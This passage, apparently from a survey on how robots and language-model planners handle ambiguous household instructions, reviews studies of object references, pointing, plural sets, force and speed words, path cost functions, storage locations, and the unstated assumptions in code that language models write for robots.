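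5. Each group of linked boxes counts as one object. AmbiVer keeps up to six groups and chooses the clearest picture of each.
6. A vision-language model receives these pictures, a map of the room from above and the instruction, and decides whether the instruction is ambiguous.

Without the merging in steps 4 and 5, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.6%. The vision-language model then received several pictures of one object, mistook them for different objects, and called clear instructions ambiguous. With no pictures or map, accuracy was 54.0%, barely better than always answering "ambiguous", so the model could judge very little from the wording alone.

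The merging rules could treat two small objects as one. Two glasses on a rack may stand ten centimetres apart, so rays to different glasses can pass within 30 centimetres of each other. If AmbiVer links them, it will count one glass and miss the ambiguity. Ding and colleagues report that AmbiVer sometimes misses the ambiguity in "bring me the cup" when there are several cups. They attribute this to identical objects being hard to tell apart in the pictures, but wrongly merging objects would have the same effect.

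AmbiVer gathers its evidence once and then gives a verdict, whereas SG-CoT, presented in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), lets a language model look up information as it reasons. A vision-language model first turns the camera image into a *scene graph*, a list of objects with their attributes and the relations between them. The language model can then search the graph for objects by name or attribute, or for relations such as "inside".

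In one example, a user asks for the block inside the red bowl. The planner looks up red bowls and finds two. It then finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other, and asks which the user wants. There is only one block of each colour, so the ambiguity comes entirely from the reference to the bowl. A system that checked only for duplicate blocks would have missed the ambiguity.

Rana and colleagues tested SG-CoT on simulated tables with blocks and bowls, with 100 trials for each kind of problem. They compared it with Inner Monologue, an earlier planner that feeds information from the surroundings back to the language model. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

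| Problem | SG-CoT noticed | SG-CoT finished the task | Inner Monologue noticed | Inner Monologue finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects match | 77% | 51% | 70% | 62% |
| No object matches | 96% | 86% | 81% | 48% |
| Instruction too vague ("place something over the green bowl") | 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

Ambiguity was hardest to detect when several objects matched the instruction. Rana and colleagues suggest that this is because the planner can pick any one of them and still satisfy the wording, whereas it can't pick up a block that isn't there. SG-CoT detected this ambiguity more often than Inner Monologue but finished the task less often. SG-CoT had to label the kind of ambiguity correctly when it asked its question, and a wrong label ended the trial.

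SG-CoT may also treat too many clear instructions as ambiguous. Rana and colleagues don't report its accuracy on the 100 clear instructions separately, but if its overall accuracy of 80% is the average of the four equally sized groups, it handled only about 48% of the clear ones correctly.

The lookups seem to matter, since overall accuracy fell from 80% to 48% when the planner received the whole graph at once instead of searching it step by step. However, every lookup depends on the graph being right. A second glass hidden behind a pot won't be in the graph, so the planner can't find it unless the robot moves its camera. None of the tests used a real robot.

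### "The heated one": references to earlier conversation

People often identify an object once and then call it "it" or "the heated one". Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, tested whether planners can follow such references by adding earlier conversation between the user and the robot to simulated household tasks. In one example, the user talks about making a baked potato and later says, "put a heated one in the sink", but the planner heats a plate instead of a potato.

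The test has 2,700 examples at nine levels of difficulty. Jiang and colleagues varied how many object names they replaced with indirect expressions, and whether the conversation was complete, contained misleading names such as "Mrs. Rose", or contained misleading names and also left out useful details. The indirect expressions reduced success by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points, depending on the planner and the conversation. The misleading names and missing details had little effect by comparison.

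Both the added conversation and the indirect expressions lowered the success rate of a version of SayCan running on LLaMA 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters. SayCan succeeded on 57.7% of tasks when it received only a clear instruction. Adding the conversation reduced this to 46.9%, even though the instruction still named every object. Success fell to about 30% when the instruction used indirect expressions, and to about 22% when most of the conversation used them.

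Most of the additional failures involved the wrong object. These errors rose from 22.6% of tasks to 53.9%, while failures in which the planner had the right object but couldn't complete the plan fell from 30.5% to 24.0%. This drop may not reflect better planning, because a task that fails on the object can't also count as a planning failure.

The language models could often identify what an expression referred to when Jiang and colleagues asked them directly, but failed to do so while planning. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the request to name the object before making a plan. In the hardest version with a complete conversation, this simple change reduced wrong-object errors from 53.9% to 40.1% of tasks. Jiang and colleagues mainly tested small models that could run on a robot, and stronger models may well make fewer of these errors.

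### Pointing at things, including things out of view

"Take that" doesn't describe the object. The robot has to work out what is meant from the speaker's gestures and position, and the object may be behind the robot. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this problem called MIEL. The robot explores the home beforehand and stores a map of the objects, so it can consider objects it can't currently see. If the speaker is out of view, the robot uses microphones to estimate where the voice is coming from and turns towards it.

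MIEL multiplies three probabilities for each object on the map. The first depends on how well the object matches the words, and the second on how close it is to the line from the speaker's eye through her wrist. The third depends on which Japanese pointing word she uses, since the language has separate words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both. MIEL passes the five most likely objects to GPT-4o, which chooses one or asks a single question.

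Oyama and colleagues tried 90 requests in a room made to look like a home, with 114 mapped objects. A third of the requests named and described the object ("bring me that stuffed pig"), a third only named its kind ("bring me that doll"), and a third just said "bring me that". The table shows how often MIEL and a person standing in the robot's place identified the right object.

| Request | MIEL without a question | MIEL with a question | Person without a question | Person with a question |
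|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and description | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| Kind only | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "That" only | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

Questions helped more when the speaker had said less. People still needed far fewer words than MIEL did, perhaps partly because they could also see where the speaker was looking. MIEL also sometimes asked poor questions. For example, it repeatedly asked what the object was used for, which wouldn't distinguish between two cups.

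MIEL scored exactly the same whether or not the speaker was in view at the start. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Oyama and colleagues recorded the voices and gestures in advance and assumed that the robot would see the gesture after turning if its estimate of the speaker's direction was off by no more than 29 degrees. Every estimate was that accurate, but estimating the direction would be harder in a noisy kitchen.

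Pointing is also less precise than it feels to the person doing it. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, model it as a cone of probability that starts at the wrist. The centre of the cone is the average of three lines, from the eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist. If δ is the angle between this centre line and the direction of an object, the likelihood of the gesture for that object is

$$P(\text{gesture} \mid \text{object}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

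where σ sets the width of the cone. Suppose σ is 15 degrees, and the two glasses are 4 and 8 degrees from the centre line while a cup on the table is 45 degrees away. These numbers are invented. The likelihoods are 0.97 and 0.87 for the glasses and 0.01 for the cup. The gesture all but rules out the cup but hardly helps the robot choose between the glasses.

On a large collection of recorded gestures, the centre of the cone missed the true direction by 14.4 degrees on average, or about half a metre at a distance of two metres. The line from eye to wrist, which MIEL uses, was the least accurate alternative, with an error of 24.4 degrees. Averaging several lines might therefore improve MIEL as well.

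LEGS-POMDP weights the likelihoods from the gesture, the words and the camera's detections, then multiplies them together. It plans a search using a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. In a simulated grid, the robot found the target in 89% of trials with both words and gesture, 71% with words alone, 62% with a gesture alone and 48% with neither.

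Wrong information reduced success more than no information did. Success fell to 17% with a wrong gesture, 9% with wrong words and 2% when the two conflicted. A robot would do better to ignore an arm movement than to misread it as pointing, so it needs some way to estimate how reliable its interpretation is.

In another simulation, He and colleagues included three identical red cups, which a phrase like "the red cup" doesn't distinguish. After ten observations from one spot, the robot's uncertainty had fallen by 61% with words and a gesture, 41% with a gesture alone and 34% with words alone. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a four-legged robot but didn't report a success rate.

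Sometimes pointing is the only practical way to show a robot which place is meant. *Point What You Mean* (2025) gives the example of a spot on a plain surface with no landmarks nearby. "Put it there" is the most informative thing a person can say, and even strong vision-language models can't find the spot from a longer description.

### What counts as "the dishes"

With a plural, the robot has to decide which objects to include. "The glass" means only one of the two glasses, but "the glasses" probably means both. Suppose there is also a fourth plate on the kitchen table, with half a sandwich on it, for a total of seven objects. "The dish" then has at most seven possible referents, but "the dishes" could mean any of 120 sets of two or more objects.

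Whether the pan counts as one of "the dishes" depends on the speaker and the task. Someone who says "wash the dishes" probably expects a clean pan at the end, but someone who says "set out the dishes for dinner" doesn't want a frying pan on the table. Some people would never call a pan a dish and would ask for it separately, so the robot has to learn this household habit too.

Whether "the dishes" includes the glasses depends on the verb. "Wash the dishes" leaves them out, while "put the dishes away" may mean only them. The clean plates in the cupboard are dishes too, but nobody would expect the robot to wash them. A robot that chooses the objects before it knows the task is therefore likely to choose the wrong ones.

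The plate with the sandwich is harder. It is a dirty dish, so it fits both the noun and the verb. It doesn't belong in the set yet because the woman hasn't finished eating, which the robot might infer from the food or from having seen her get up a minute ago to fetch a drink. Once she finishes, the plate does belong. A program that lists the dirty dishes at the start and works through them will leave that plate behind, or take it too early if the list included it.

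It is tempting to handle all this by giving each object its own probability of belonging. Suppose the robot gives each plate in the sink 0.95, the pan 0.6, each glass 0.1 and the plate in use 0.2. The most likely set is then the three plates and the pan. If the probabilities are independent, the chance that this set is exactly right is

$$0.95^3 \times 0.6 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.33$$

But the three plates almost certainly belong together, and so do the two glasses. If each group is either entirely in or entirely out, the chance of having the right set rises to 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.41, although no object's probability has changed. So the robot needs to account for which objects go together as well as how likely each one is to be included. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the pan, and confirming that it belongs would raise the chance to about 0.68.

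A robot can sometimes tell from the scene how many objects an instruction refers to. In the household problem by Tan and colleagues, it could tell how many forks to bring from the three plates on the table. Words such as "all" and "both" also help, though with "all the dishes" it is still unclear whether the pan counts as a dish.

Existing tests provide little evidence of how well robots handle instructions that refer to several objects. Ding and colleagues define an instruction as clear if it picks out one object or a fixed set of objects. Yet they give "Please open the kitchen cabinets" as an example of instance ambiguity, because there are several cabinets and nothing in the instruction distinguishes them. Many people would take it to mean all of them. Rana and colleagues define their hardest case as one with more than one matching object, so the same problem arises if a user asks for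 "the plates". Jiang and colleagues left out tasks that involve moving two objects because robots couldn't complete them reliably.

The closest evidence is a second test by Inadumi and colleagues, which used descriptions that do refer to several objects in a picture. The better version of GPT-5.6 scored 0.76, compared with 0.65 on the ambiguous requests. Models again left objects out more often than they added wrong ones. A robot with the same weakness would tend to leave a plate in the sink, which is easier to put right than washing one that someone is still eating from. But the descriptions in that test had agreed answers, so the score doesn't show whether a model could tell that this speaker's "dishes" include the pan.

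## How the action is to be done: parameter ambiguity

Suppose the robot has settled the task, which is washing by hand, and the objects, which are the three plates, the pan and a glass that the woman has just put in the sink. It still can't start, because nobody has told it how hot the water should be or how hard to scrub. These details are the parameters θ, and most requests leave out nearly all of them. The table separates the parameters limited by physics or safety from those that depend on the person or the home.

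| Parameter | Limits from physics or safety | What is left to the person or the home |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature | Hot enough to shift grease, too cool to scald | Hotter or cooler within that range |
| Grip force | Enough to hold the object, too little to break it | Almost nothing |
| Scrubbing pressure | Enough to remove food, too little to damage the surface | How much wear on the pan she accepts |
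| Speed | Slow enough to stop before hitting someone | What feels comfortable to stand next to |
| Order | Few | Glass first, or pan first so that it can dry |
| Path past the person | No collision | How much room she wants |
| Where things go | The object has to fit | Which rack, shelf or cupboard |
| When to stop | No food left | How clean counts as clean |

Grip force is the easiest of these to calculate. A gripper with two fingers holds an object by friction. If F is the push of both fingers added together and μ is the friction coefficient, then μF has to be at least the object's weight. For a glass of 0.3 kg and a wet-surface μ of 0.3 (both invented),

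$$F \geq \frac{mg}{\mu} = \frac{0.3 \times 9.8}{0.3} = 9.8 \text{ newtons}$$

If the glass cracks at 40 newtons, a force of 15 or 25 will do equally well, and the woman has no reason to care which. She does have reason to care which cupboard the robot chooses, because the glass fits in any of them but she'll have to look for it if the robot picks the wrong one. Knowing more about glass would help the robot choose a force, but knowing more about cupboards in general wouldn't tell it which one she uses.

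### From vague words to numbers

People sometimes mention a parameter, but they usually describe it with a word like "gently" or "close". The motors need a number, and there are several ways to get one.

A *threshold* is a fixed cut-off, such as 30 centimetres for "close". It is easy to program and check, but it treats 29 and 31 centimetres differently when the speaker wouldn't.

A *probability distribution* gives the probability that the speaker meant each value. Suppose the robot interprets "gently" as a grip of 8 newtons with probability 0.3, 12 newtons with probability 0.5 and 16 newtons with probability 0.2. The robot would drop the wet glass at 8 newtons, so it can remove that value and rescale the others to 0.71 for 12 newtons and 0.29 for 16 newtons. These probabilities give the robot a force to use and a measure of its uncertainty.

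A *cost function* gives each possible action a penalty, so the robot can weigh a vague wish against other aims, such as finishing quickly.

Each method needs numbers, which researchers often choose themselves. In *Tabero*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to connect adverbs with grip force in simulation. They replayed recorded motions with a gripper that behaved like a stiffer or softer spring. Its steady force is roughly Kδ, where K is the stiffness and δ is how far the fingers try to close beyond the object's surface. The researchers set K to 2,000 newtons per metre for "firmly" and "tightly", and to 500 or 200 for "gently" and "softly". If δ were five millimetres, for example, those settings would give forces of about 10, 2.5 and 1 newtons.

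The table shows what three of the trained models did on nine tasks.

| Training | "Firmly": force | "Firmly": success | "Gently": force | "Gently": success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gently" = 25% | 31.3 N | 87% | 8.5 N | 79% |
| "Gently" = 10% | 32.4 N | 86% | 3.7 N | 52% |
| "Gently" = 10%, no touch, gripper only opens or closes | 35.8 N | 86% | 34.6 N | 87% |

In the second row, the word "gently" causes failures because objects tend to slip at such low forces. The third model gripped almost as hard with the word as without it, yet it has the highest success rate under "gently", so a test that measured only success would rank it first.

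Wu and colleagues conclude that a sense of touch is critical, but their results suggest that training the model to predict the right force mattered more. A version trained this way without touch input gripped with 30.4 newtons for "firmly" and 3.1 for "gently", although its controller still measured the force. Words missing from the training were harder. "Lightly" produced 14.5 newtons, about four times as much as "gently" and not far below the 18.1 for "forcefully".

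The right force for a word like "softly" also depends on the task. In *Tactile-VLA* (2025), a robot that had learned "softly" and "hard" while plugging in a USB stick used 0.75 newtons for "gently" and 1.98 for "firmly". On another task, for which its training included no words about force, it used 4.68 newtons for "softly" and 9.13 for "hard". It therefore used more than twice as much force for "softly" on the second task as for "firmly" on the first. This is reasonable, since people also press harder on a stiff plug, but it means a robot can't use one fixed force for "softly" on every task.

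In *Tacinf*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with four trained models on a real robot. Average grip force was higher for "firm" instructions than for "gentle" ones on all three tasks, though the forces varied from object to object. The team also left out the adverb for jobs such as wiping a blackboard, which need a firm push even when the instruction doesn't include the word "firmly". Scrubbing a pan also needs a firm push, so "scrub it gently" means less pressure than usual for scrubbing, which may still be more than the pressure of a firm grip on a glass.

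*TempoBridge* (2026) adjusts a robot's speed to match words such as "quickly" and "slowly" by scaling its joint movements up or down for each part of an instruction. When the instruction said "quickly" for one part of a task and "slowly" for the other, the arm moved faster in the "quickly" part on all three real-robot tasks, and swapping the words reversed which part was faster. A version of π0.5 trained on the same tasks changed its speed less, and less consistently.

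Since these words are relative, a robot can also treat them as changes to what it is already doing. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) prompts a language model to turn each remark into multipliers for speed and force. A multiplier above 1 makes the robot faster or firmer, one below 1 makes it slower or gentler, and "just a bit faster" gets a smaller change than "faster". The model can also signal that the robot should stop or needs to ask a question. Using multipliers avoids having to define "gentle" in newtons, but the result is only as good as the starting value, which may be a default that nobody chose for this person. The prompt also tells the model to ignore remarks that contain no clear directive, such as "I'm sore", although for a robot that touches people, that remark could well be a reason to press less.

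### "Stay away from the laptop" as a cost

Cost functions are most useful for planning paths, where avoiding one thing usually means taking a longer route or passing closer to something else. Language models can help build these functions. Language-to-Rewards has a model write a scoring formula from an instruction, and VoxPoser builds a three-dimensional map of how good or bad each place is for the arm, as *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) describes.

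Here is an invented example. The robot has to carry a full mug one metre across the kitchen table, and the centre of a laptop lies halfway along the straight line. Someone says "stay away from the laptop". The robot can move h metres sideways, pass the laptop and move back, so the path is 1 + 2h metres long. If anything under 0.4 metres counts as too close, a simple cost for h between 0 and 0.4 is

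$$C(h) = \underbrace{1 + 2h}_{\text{path length}} + \underbrace{w\,(0.4 - h)^2}_{\text{penalty for being too close}}$$

The weight w determines how much the laptop matters compared with a short path. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2 = 2w(0.4 − h), so the best sideways distance is h = 0.4 − 1/w. When w is 2.5 or less, the best path is straight.

| Weight w | Distance from the laptop's centre | Path length |
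|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 cm | 1.00 m |
| 5 | 20 cm | 1.40 m |
| 10 | 30 cm | 1.60 m |
| 20 | 35 cm | 1.70 m |

The cost function includes the instruction in every row, but in the top row the robot still carries the coffee directly over the keyboard. A programmer who checked only that the cost function included the laptop would miss this.

Now suppose the person watches the robot pass at 30 centimetres and says "even further", which doesn't specify a weight, a margin or a formula for the penalty. Doubling the weight gains only five centimetres, and no weight will push the path beyond 40, because the penalty is zero from there on. To pass further away than that, the robot would have to increase the margin. If the penalty weren't squared, the path would go straight for any weight below 2 and jump to the full 40 centimetres for any weight above it, instead of shifting gradually.

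### Working out what "stay away" refers to

One way to get the weights is to show the robot a good path. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a *reward function*, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, from demonstrated paths. But many reward functions fit the same demonstration. If someone guides the arm around a laptop and closer to herself, she may have wanted it far from the laptop or near to her, or she may just have moved it in a curve. A verbal instruction could clarify what she wanted, but people often say only "stay away", without mentioning from what.

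Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use the words and the demonstration to clarify each other:

1. A person demonstrates a path and gives a short command, such as "stay away".
2. A language model (GPT-5) compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. It looks for a fuller command that explains the difference, such as "stay away from the table". If the path avoids two objects, it can return two commands.
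3. Another model (GPT-4o) reads the fuller command and a list of 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the position of the gripper and of the laptop. It marks each number 1 if it matters for the command and 0 if it doesn't. This list of marks is the *mask*.
4. A neural network learns a reward function from the demonstrations, the commands and the masks.
5. The robot takes the path with the highest reward.

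In step 4, the training adds random noise to each number marked 0 and penalises the network if its reward changes. With s for the original numbers, s⁽ʲ⁾ for the same numbers with noise added to the j-th, m for the mask, ℓ for the command and r for the reward, the penalty for one moment of a path is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1 - m_j)\,\left| r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell) \right|$$

If the command concerns only the table, the network learns that moving the laptop shouldn't affect the score. Deleting the numbers marked 0 would be simpler, but if the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network could never use it. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh the mistake.

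Hwang and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The simulated users cared about up to five things: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the mug was upright. Each could count for a path, count against it, or not matter, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The main measure was how often the learned reward function scored the better of two paths higher.

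Masked IRL was tested against two baselines. LC-RL, an earlier method, gives the network the command but no mask, and the other baseline deletes the numbers marked 0. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language. To match it, LC-RL needed about 4.7 times as much data on average, and the deletion method needed up to 33% more data than Masked IRL. The deletion method did badly when the masks came from the language model instead of being perfect, especially with many demonstrations.

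Hwang and colleagues made vague commands from six simple preferences by leaving out either the object ("stay close") or the relation ("table"). The language model's suggestions included the right command 76.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 42% of the time, because there were three possible objects and two possible relations. The clarified commands also led to better masks, with an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for vague commands and 0.88 for clear ones. Masked IRL with clarified commands had a 21.4% higher win rate than LC-RL with vague ones, but the comparison favors Masked IRL because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run. A robot in a home couldn't tell which run was most accurate.

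The Masked IRL study also included 1,200 demonstrations by two experts on a real arm, covering 50 preferences. The gap between the chosen path and the best available path was 44.8% smaller for Masked IRL than for LC-RL. MIT AeroAstro's 2026 article on the work, *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, describes the arm wiping a table while "staying close" to it and handing over a bag of chips while "staying away" from both the person and the table.

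The method needs a person to show the robot what they mean. Masked IRL already did well with five demonstrations per preference, but even five are more than most people would give for one remark. Someone who calls "stay away" while rinsing a pan gives none, so the robot has no difference between two paths to explain.

### Extending a caution to similar things

Even a complete instruction may cover less than the speaker wants. Someone who says "don't spill coffee on my laptop" would presumably be just as annoyed about her phone. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, presents a system called FLEX that tries to fill this gap. It keeps a list of *features*, measurable things such as the distance to the laptop, and uses GPT-4o to edit the list after each correction:

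1. **Add.** If no feature on the list explains the correction, the model names a new one and writes code to compute it. Here it adds distance to the laptop.
2. **Generalize.** The model states the purpose behind the correction, then broadens features to match it, using properties listed for each object. The laptop and the phone are both "electronic", so the feature becomes distance to electronics.
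3. **Mask.** The model removes features that no longer matter, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The weights then come from demonstrations, as in Masked IRL. A sample function in FLEX's prompts uses the same 0.4 margin as the example above, but adds up how far the mug falls short of it along the path, without squaring the shortfall. The function measures only horizontal distance, so lifting the mug higher over the laptop doesn't reduce the penalty. This suits a mug of coffee, since a spill from higher up would still fall on the laptop. The whole update takes about five seconds, according to Geekweek.

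On a small simulated grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven kinds of situation, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. When the only edit needed was to generalize, it scored 0.91, while three other methods scored between 0.59 and 0.72. The researchers also asked 12 people to type corrections for a simulated arm carrying coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile objects. The participants rated FLEX better at understanding what they wanted than a method that only adds features and a method that only removes them.

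These tests can't show how often the extension is unwelcome, because the researchers fixed the preference in advance and it always covered the whole category. Participants saw the ideal path and corrected the robot until its path matched, so they couldn't choose a preference about the laptop alone.

In a home, a woman who tells a robot to stay away from her laptop may not want it to avoid all electronics. She may be on a video call and not want an arm in the picture. The robot should then avoid the camera's view, and her phone is irrelevant. Or she may worry about only one device. A category can also be too broad for the job. A dishwasher is electronic, so a robot that keeps wet plates away from electronics can't load it. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX handles widely shared preferences well but fails with personal or counterintuitive ones. *GIFT* (2026), which describes a related method,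 warns that language models can be unpredictable in how broadly they interpret someone's purpose, and its system has no way to hold back when it is unsure.

Whether to extend a caution anyway depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Avoiding a phone unnecessarily delays the robot by a second or two, while spilling coffee on the phone may ruin it. Extending the caution is therefore a good default when there is plenty of room, but a bad one when it blocks the only route to the sink.

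Watching the robot may not reveal which rule it has learned. In one of FLEX's test sequences, the robot carries coffee near a laptop and a phone that lie so close together that any path around one avoids both. The user is satisfied, although the robot's list of objects to avoid contains only the laptop. The mistake appears when someone takes the laptop away and the robot carries the coffee over the phone.

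### Where things go

Once the glass is clean, the robot has to put it somewhere. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) measures how well people and models can guess where items are stored in a kitchen. In its Stored Household Item Challenge, a person or model gets a photograph of a kitchen and the name of an item, and has to choose which visible drawer or cupboard holds it.

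Three annotators labelled pictures from a public collection, with about 16 containers in each. On the examples that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.354 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the share of pairs of answers that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means it is perfect. If one pair in 16 would agree by chance, a kappa of 0.354 means that two annotators chose the same container about 39% of the time. Levi Richter and colleagues call this "fair" agreement. Kappa was higher for bottle openers (0.494) and plates (0.478) than for plastic food containers (0.272).

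The harder test used 100 examples from 74 participants' homes, where the owners had marked the true location.

| Who or what chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three human annotators | 27%, 36% and 38% |
| NOAM, the researchers' own system | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| Random choice | 6% |
| Four other multimodal model families | 1–5% |

NOAM describes each container in words, such as a narrow cupboard above the counter, and prompts a language model to choose one. GPT-4o and the other multimodal models scored low partly because they had to draw a box around the container, while the annotators and NOAM chose from a list. These models are also old, and newer ones may do much better.

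The human annotators had common sense about mugs and drawers from using kitchens all their lives, but they were still wrong about two times out of three. The photograph didn't contain the answer, because two households with identical cupboards can fill them differently, so a stronger model would face the same problem.

The scores make the task look slightly harder than it is for a robot. Choosing the drawer next to the right one counts as a complete miss, but a robot could open that drawer, see tea towels and try the next. To put away the clean glass, it could open cupboards until it found the other glasses. Searching the kitchen would not tell it how close to her it may pass, or whether she would rather leave the pan to soak. For those, it depends on what she says or does, now or on an earlier evening that it remembers.

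## Why robot code written by a language model assumes an intent

When a language model writes a robot's program, the program often already assumes an answer to a question the robot could have asked, such as whether to leave the pan to soak. Here is a made-up example, including the numbers, of what a model might write for "help me with the dishes".

```
def load_dishwasher():                               # 1
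    plates = find_objects("dirty plate")             # 2
    for plate in plates:                             # 3
        pick_up(plate, force=12)                     # 4
        place_in(plate, "dishwasher", rack="lower")  # 5
    add_detergent(grams=20)                          # 6
    close_door("dishwasher")                         # 7
    start("dishwasher", celsius=65)                  # 8
    say("The dishes are done.")                      # 9
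load_dishwasher()                                    # 10
```

| Line | What it assumes | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Help" means loading the dishwasher | She wants someone to dry |
| 2 | "The dishes" are the dirty plates | The pan counts too |
| 3 | She wants all three plates done | She is about to wash one herself |
| 4 | 12 newtons will hold a plate | A wet plate needs more |
| 5 | The plates can go in unrinsed | She always rinses them first |
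| 6 | 20 grams of detergent is right | She uses less for a small load |
| 7 | Nothing else needs to go in | More plates are coming after dinner |
| 8 | The machine should run now, at 65 °C | She runs it at night, on a cooler setting |
| 9 | The job ends here | The pan is still dirty |
| 10 | The robot can start without checking | She would like to hear the plan first |

Line 1 sets the goal g, lines 2, 3 and 7 set the objects S, and the arguments in lines 4, 5, 6 and 8 set parameters θ. Each of the ten guesses is reasonable, but if each were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The real figure would differ because the guesses depend on each other. For example, if she wanted the plates dried, line 1 would be wrong and the rest would hardly matter.

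Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, calls such guesses in ordinary software *implicit assumptions*. A statement is an implicit assumption if the request doesn't contain it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also fit the request but make the code behave differently. By this test, line 1 is clearly an assumption. Line 4 is borderline because, as with the glass earlier, any force within the safe range works equally well.

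Wu counted 676 implicit assumptions in 180 programs that language models had written from ambiguous requests. Every program had at least two, and the average was 3.8. GPT-4o's program for the request "find two numbers that add up to the target" was only seven lines long but contained four assumptions, including that the user wanted the positions of the numbers in the list rather than the numbers themselves.

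### Possible causes

At least five things could lead a model to guess silently. Measurements support some of them, and the others are inferences from how these systems work.

| Possible cause | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|
| A program needs concrete values | Inferred from how programs work |
| The robot's function library often has no way to ask | Inferred |
| The prompt demands code and shows only clear requests | Effect of prompts measured in general software, inferred for robots |
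| The system keeps one program and discards the alternatives | Inferred |
| Benchmarks score against one intended task | The scoring is documented; its effect on models is inferred |

A call such as `place_in(plate, "dishwasher")` won't run without a place, so the model has to supply one even if the person didn't. This doesn't force it to guess, however, because a program can also get the value from her:

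```
place = ask("Where should the plates go?")
```

That line works only if the robot's library includes an `ask` function. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o programs a robot arm with library functions such as `move_to`, `open_gripper`, `reduce_speed` and `avoid_collision`. These examples all control motion, and none gets information from the user. When the arm moved too fast, GPT-4o kept changing the number in `reduce_speed` until the warnings stopped, instead of trying a different motion. A model that relies this heavily on the available functions would probably rarely ask the user anything without a function for it, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

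The prompt may discourage questions as well. In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) told the models to write Python for a robot arm and not to add explanations outside code comments. They counted any such text as a failure because the robot couldn't run it, so a question in plain English would presumably have failed too. Their prompt also contained sample requests with the matching code, which taught the model to respond to a request with a program. The one exception was when an instruction gave the limits of the robot's workspace. Models then sometimes replied in words that an object was out of reach, and Ying and colleagues counted this as a success.

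A further cause is that the robot receives only one program, with no record of the other readings. How often the model would settle on a different reading depends partly on a setting called *temperature*. If the model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it chooses that option with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the choice of task depends on the first word of the function's name, and the model gives "load" a probability of 0.40, "wash" 0.35 and "dry" 0.25. At a temperature of 1, it chooses "load" 40% of the time. At 0.1 it does so 79% of the time, and at 0 it always does. Ying and colleagues used 0.1, and *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 0. (This is not the Ahn who led the work on SayCan.) Low temperatures make a robot more predictable, but they also hide the model's uncertainty. Someone who repeated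 the request would get the same program again and might conclude that no other task was likely. Comparing several candidate plans can reveal the uncertainty, as a later section explains.

Benchmarks may reinforce the habit of assuming an intent. According to *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), widely used coding tests such as HumanEval and MBPP have concise, well-defined requirements. If a test accepts only code, a model gets no points for asking a question but gets a point whenever its guess matches the intended answer. Developers who use such scores to choose or train models will therefore favour guessing, although nobody has shown how much this contributes to the habit.

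In *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) examined 155 plot requests from a test set whose creators had written them to be unambiguous. They judged 57% to be ambiguous. About three-quarters of the ambiguous requests left out a setting or function that the intended plot needed, such as the shape of a marker or the position of a legend. These missing details are much like the rack and the water temperature in the dishwasher program. The judgments are somewhat subjective, since annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 25 (a kappa of 0.59).

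### Robots with less detailed instructions

Ying and colleagues measured how the amount of detail in an instruction affects generated robot code. They gave eight language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, eight tasks for a simulated robot arm. The models worked within VoxPoser for all eight tasks and also within Code as Policies for three of them. The researchers tested each combination of model, task and instruction 50 times.

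The least detailed instructions named only an object and an action. More detailed ones added a purpose, and the most detailed also added a condition, such as the limits of the robot's workspace. The table shows the combined results of all eight models on one VoxPoser task, putting rubbish in a bin. Each row covers 400 attempts.

| Instruction | Success | Output the robot couldn't run | Steps in the wrong order | Outside the robot's reach | Gripper at a bad angle |
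|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and action ("throw the rubbish") | 198 | 74 | 90 | 38 | 0 |
| With a purpose ("drop the rubbish into the bin") | 234 | 87 | 24 | 23 | 32 |
| With a purpose and a condition | 274 | 82 | 24 | 20 | 0 |

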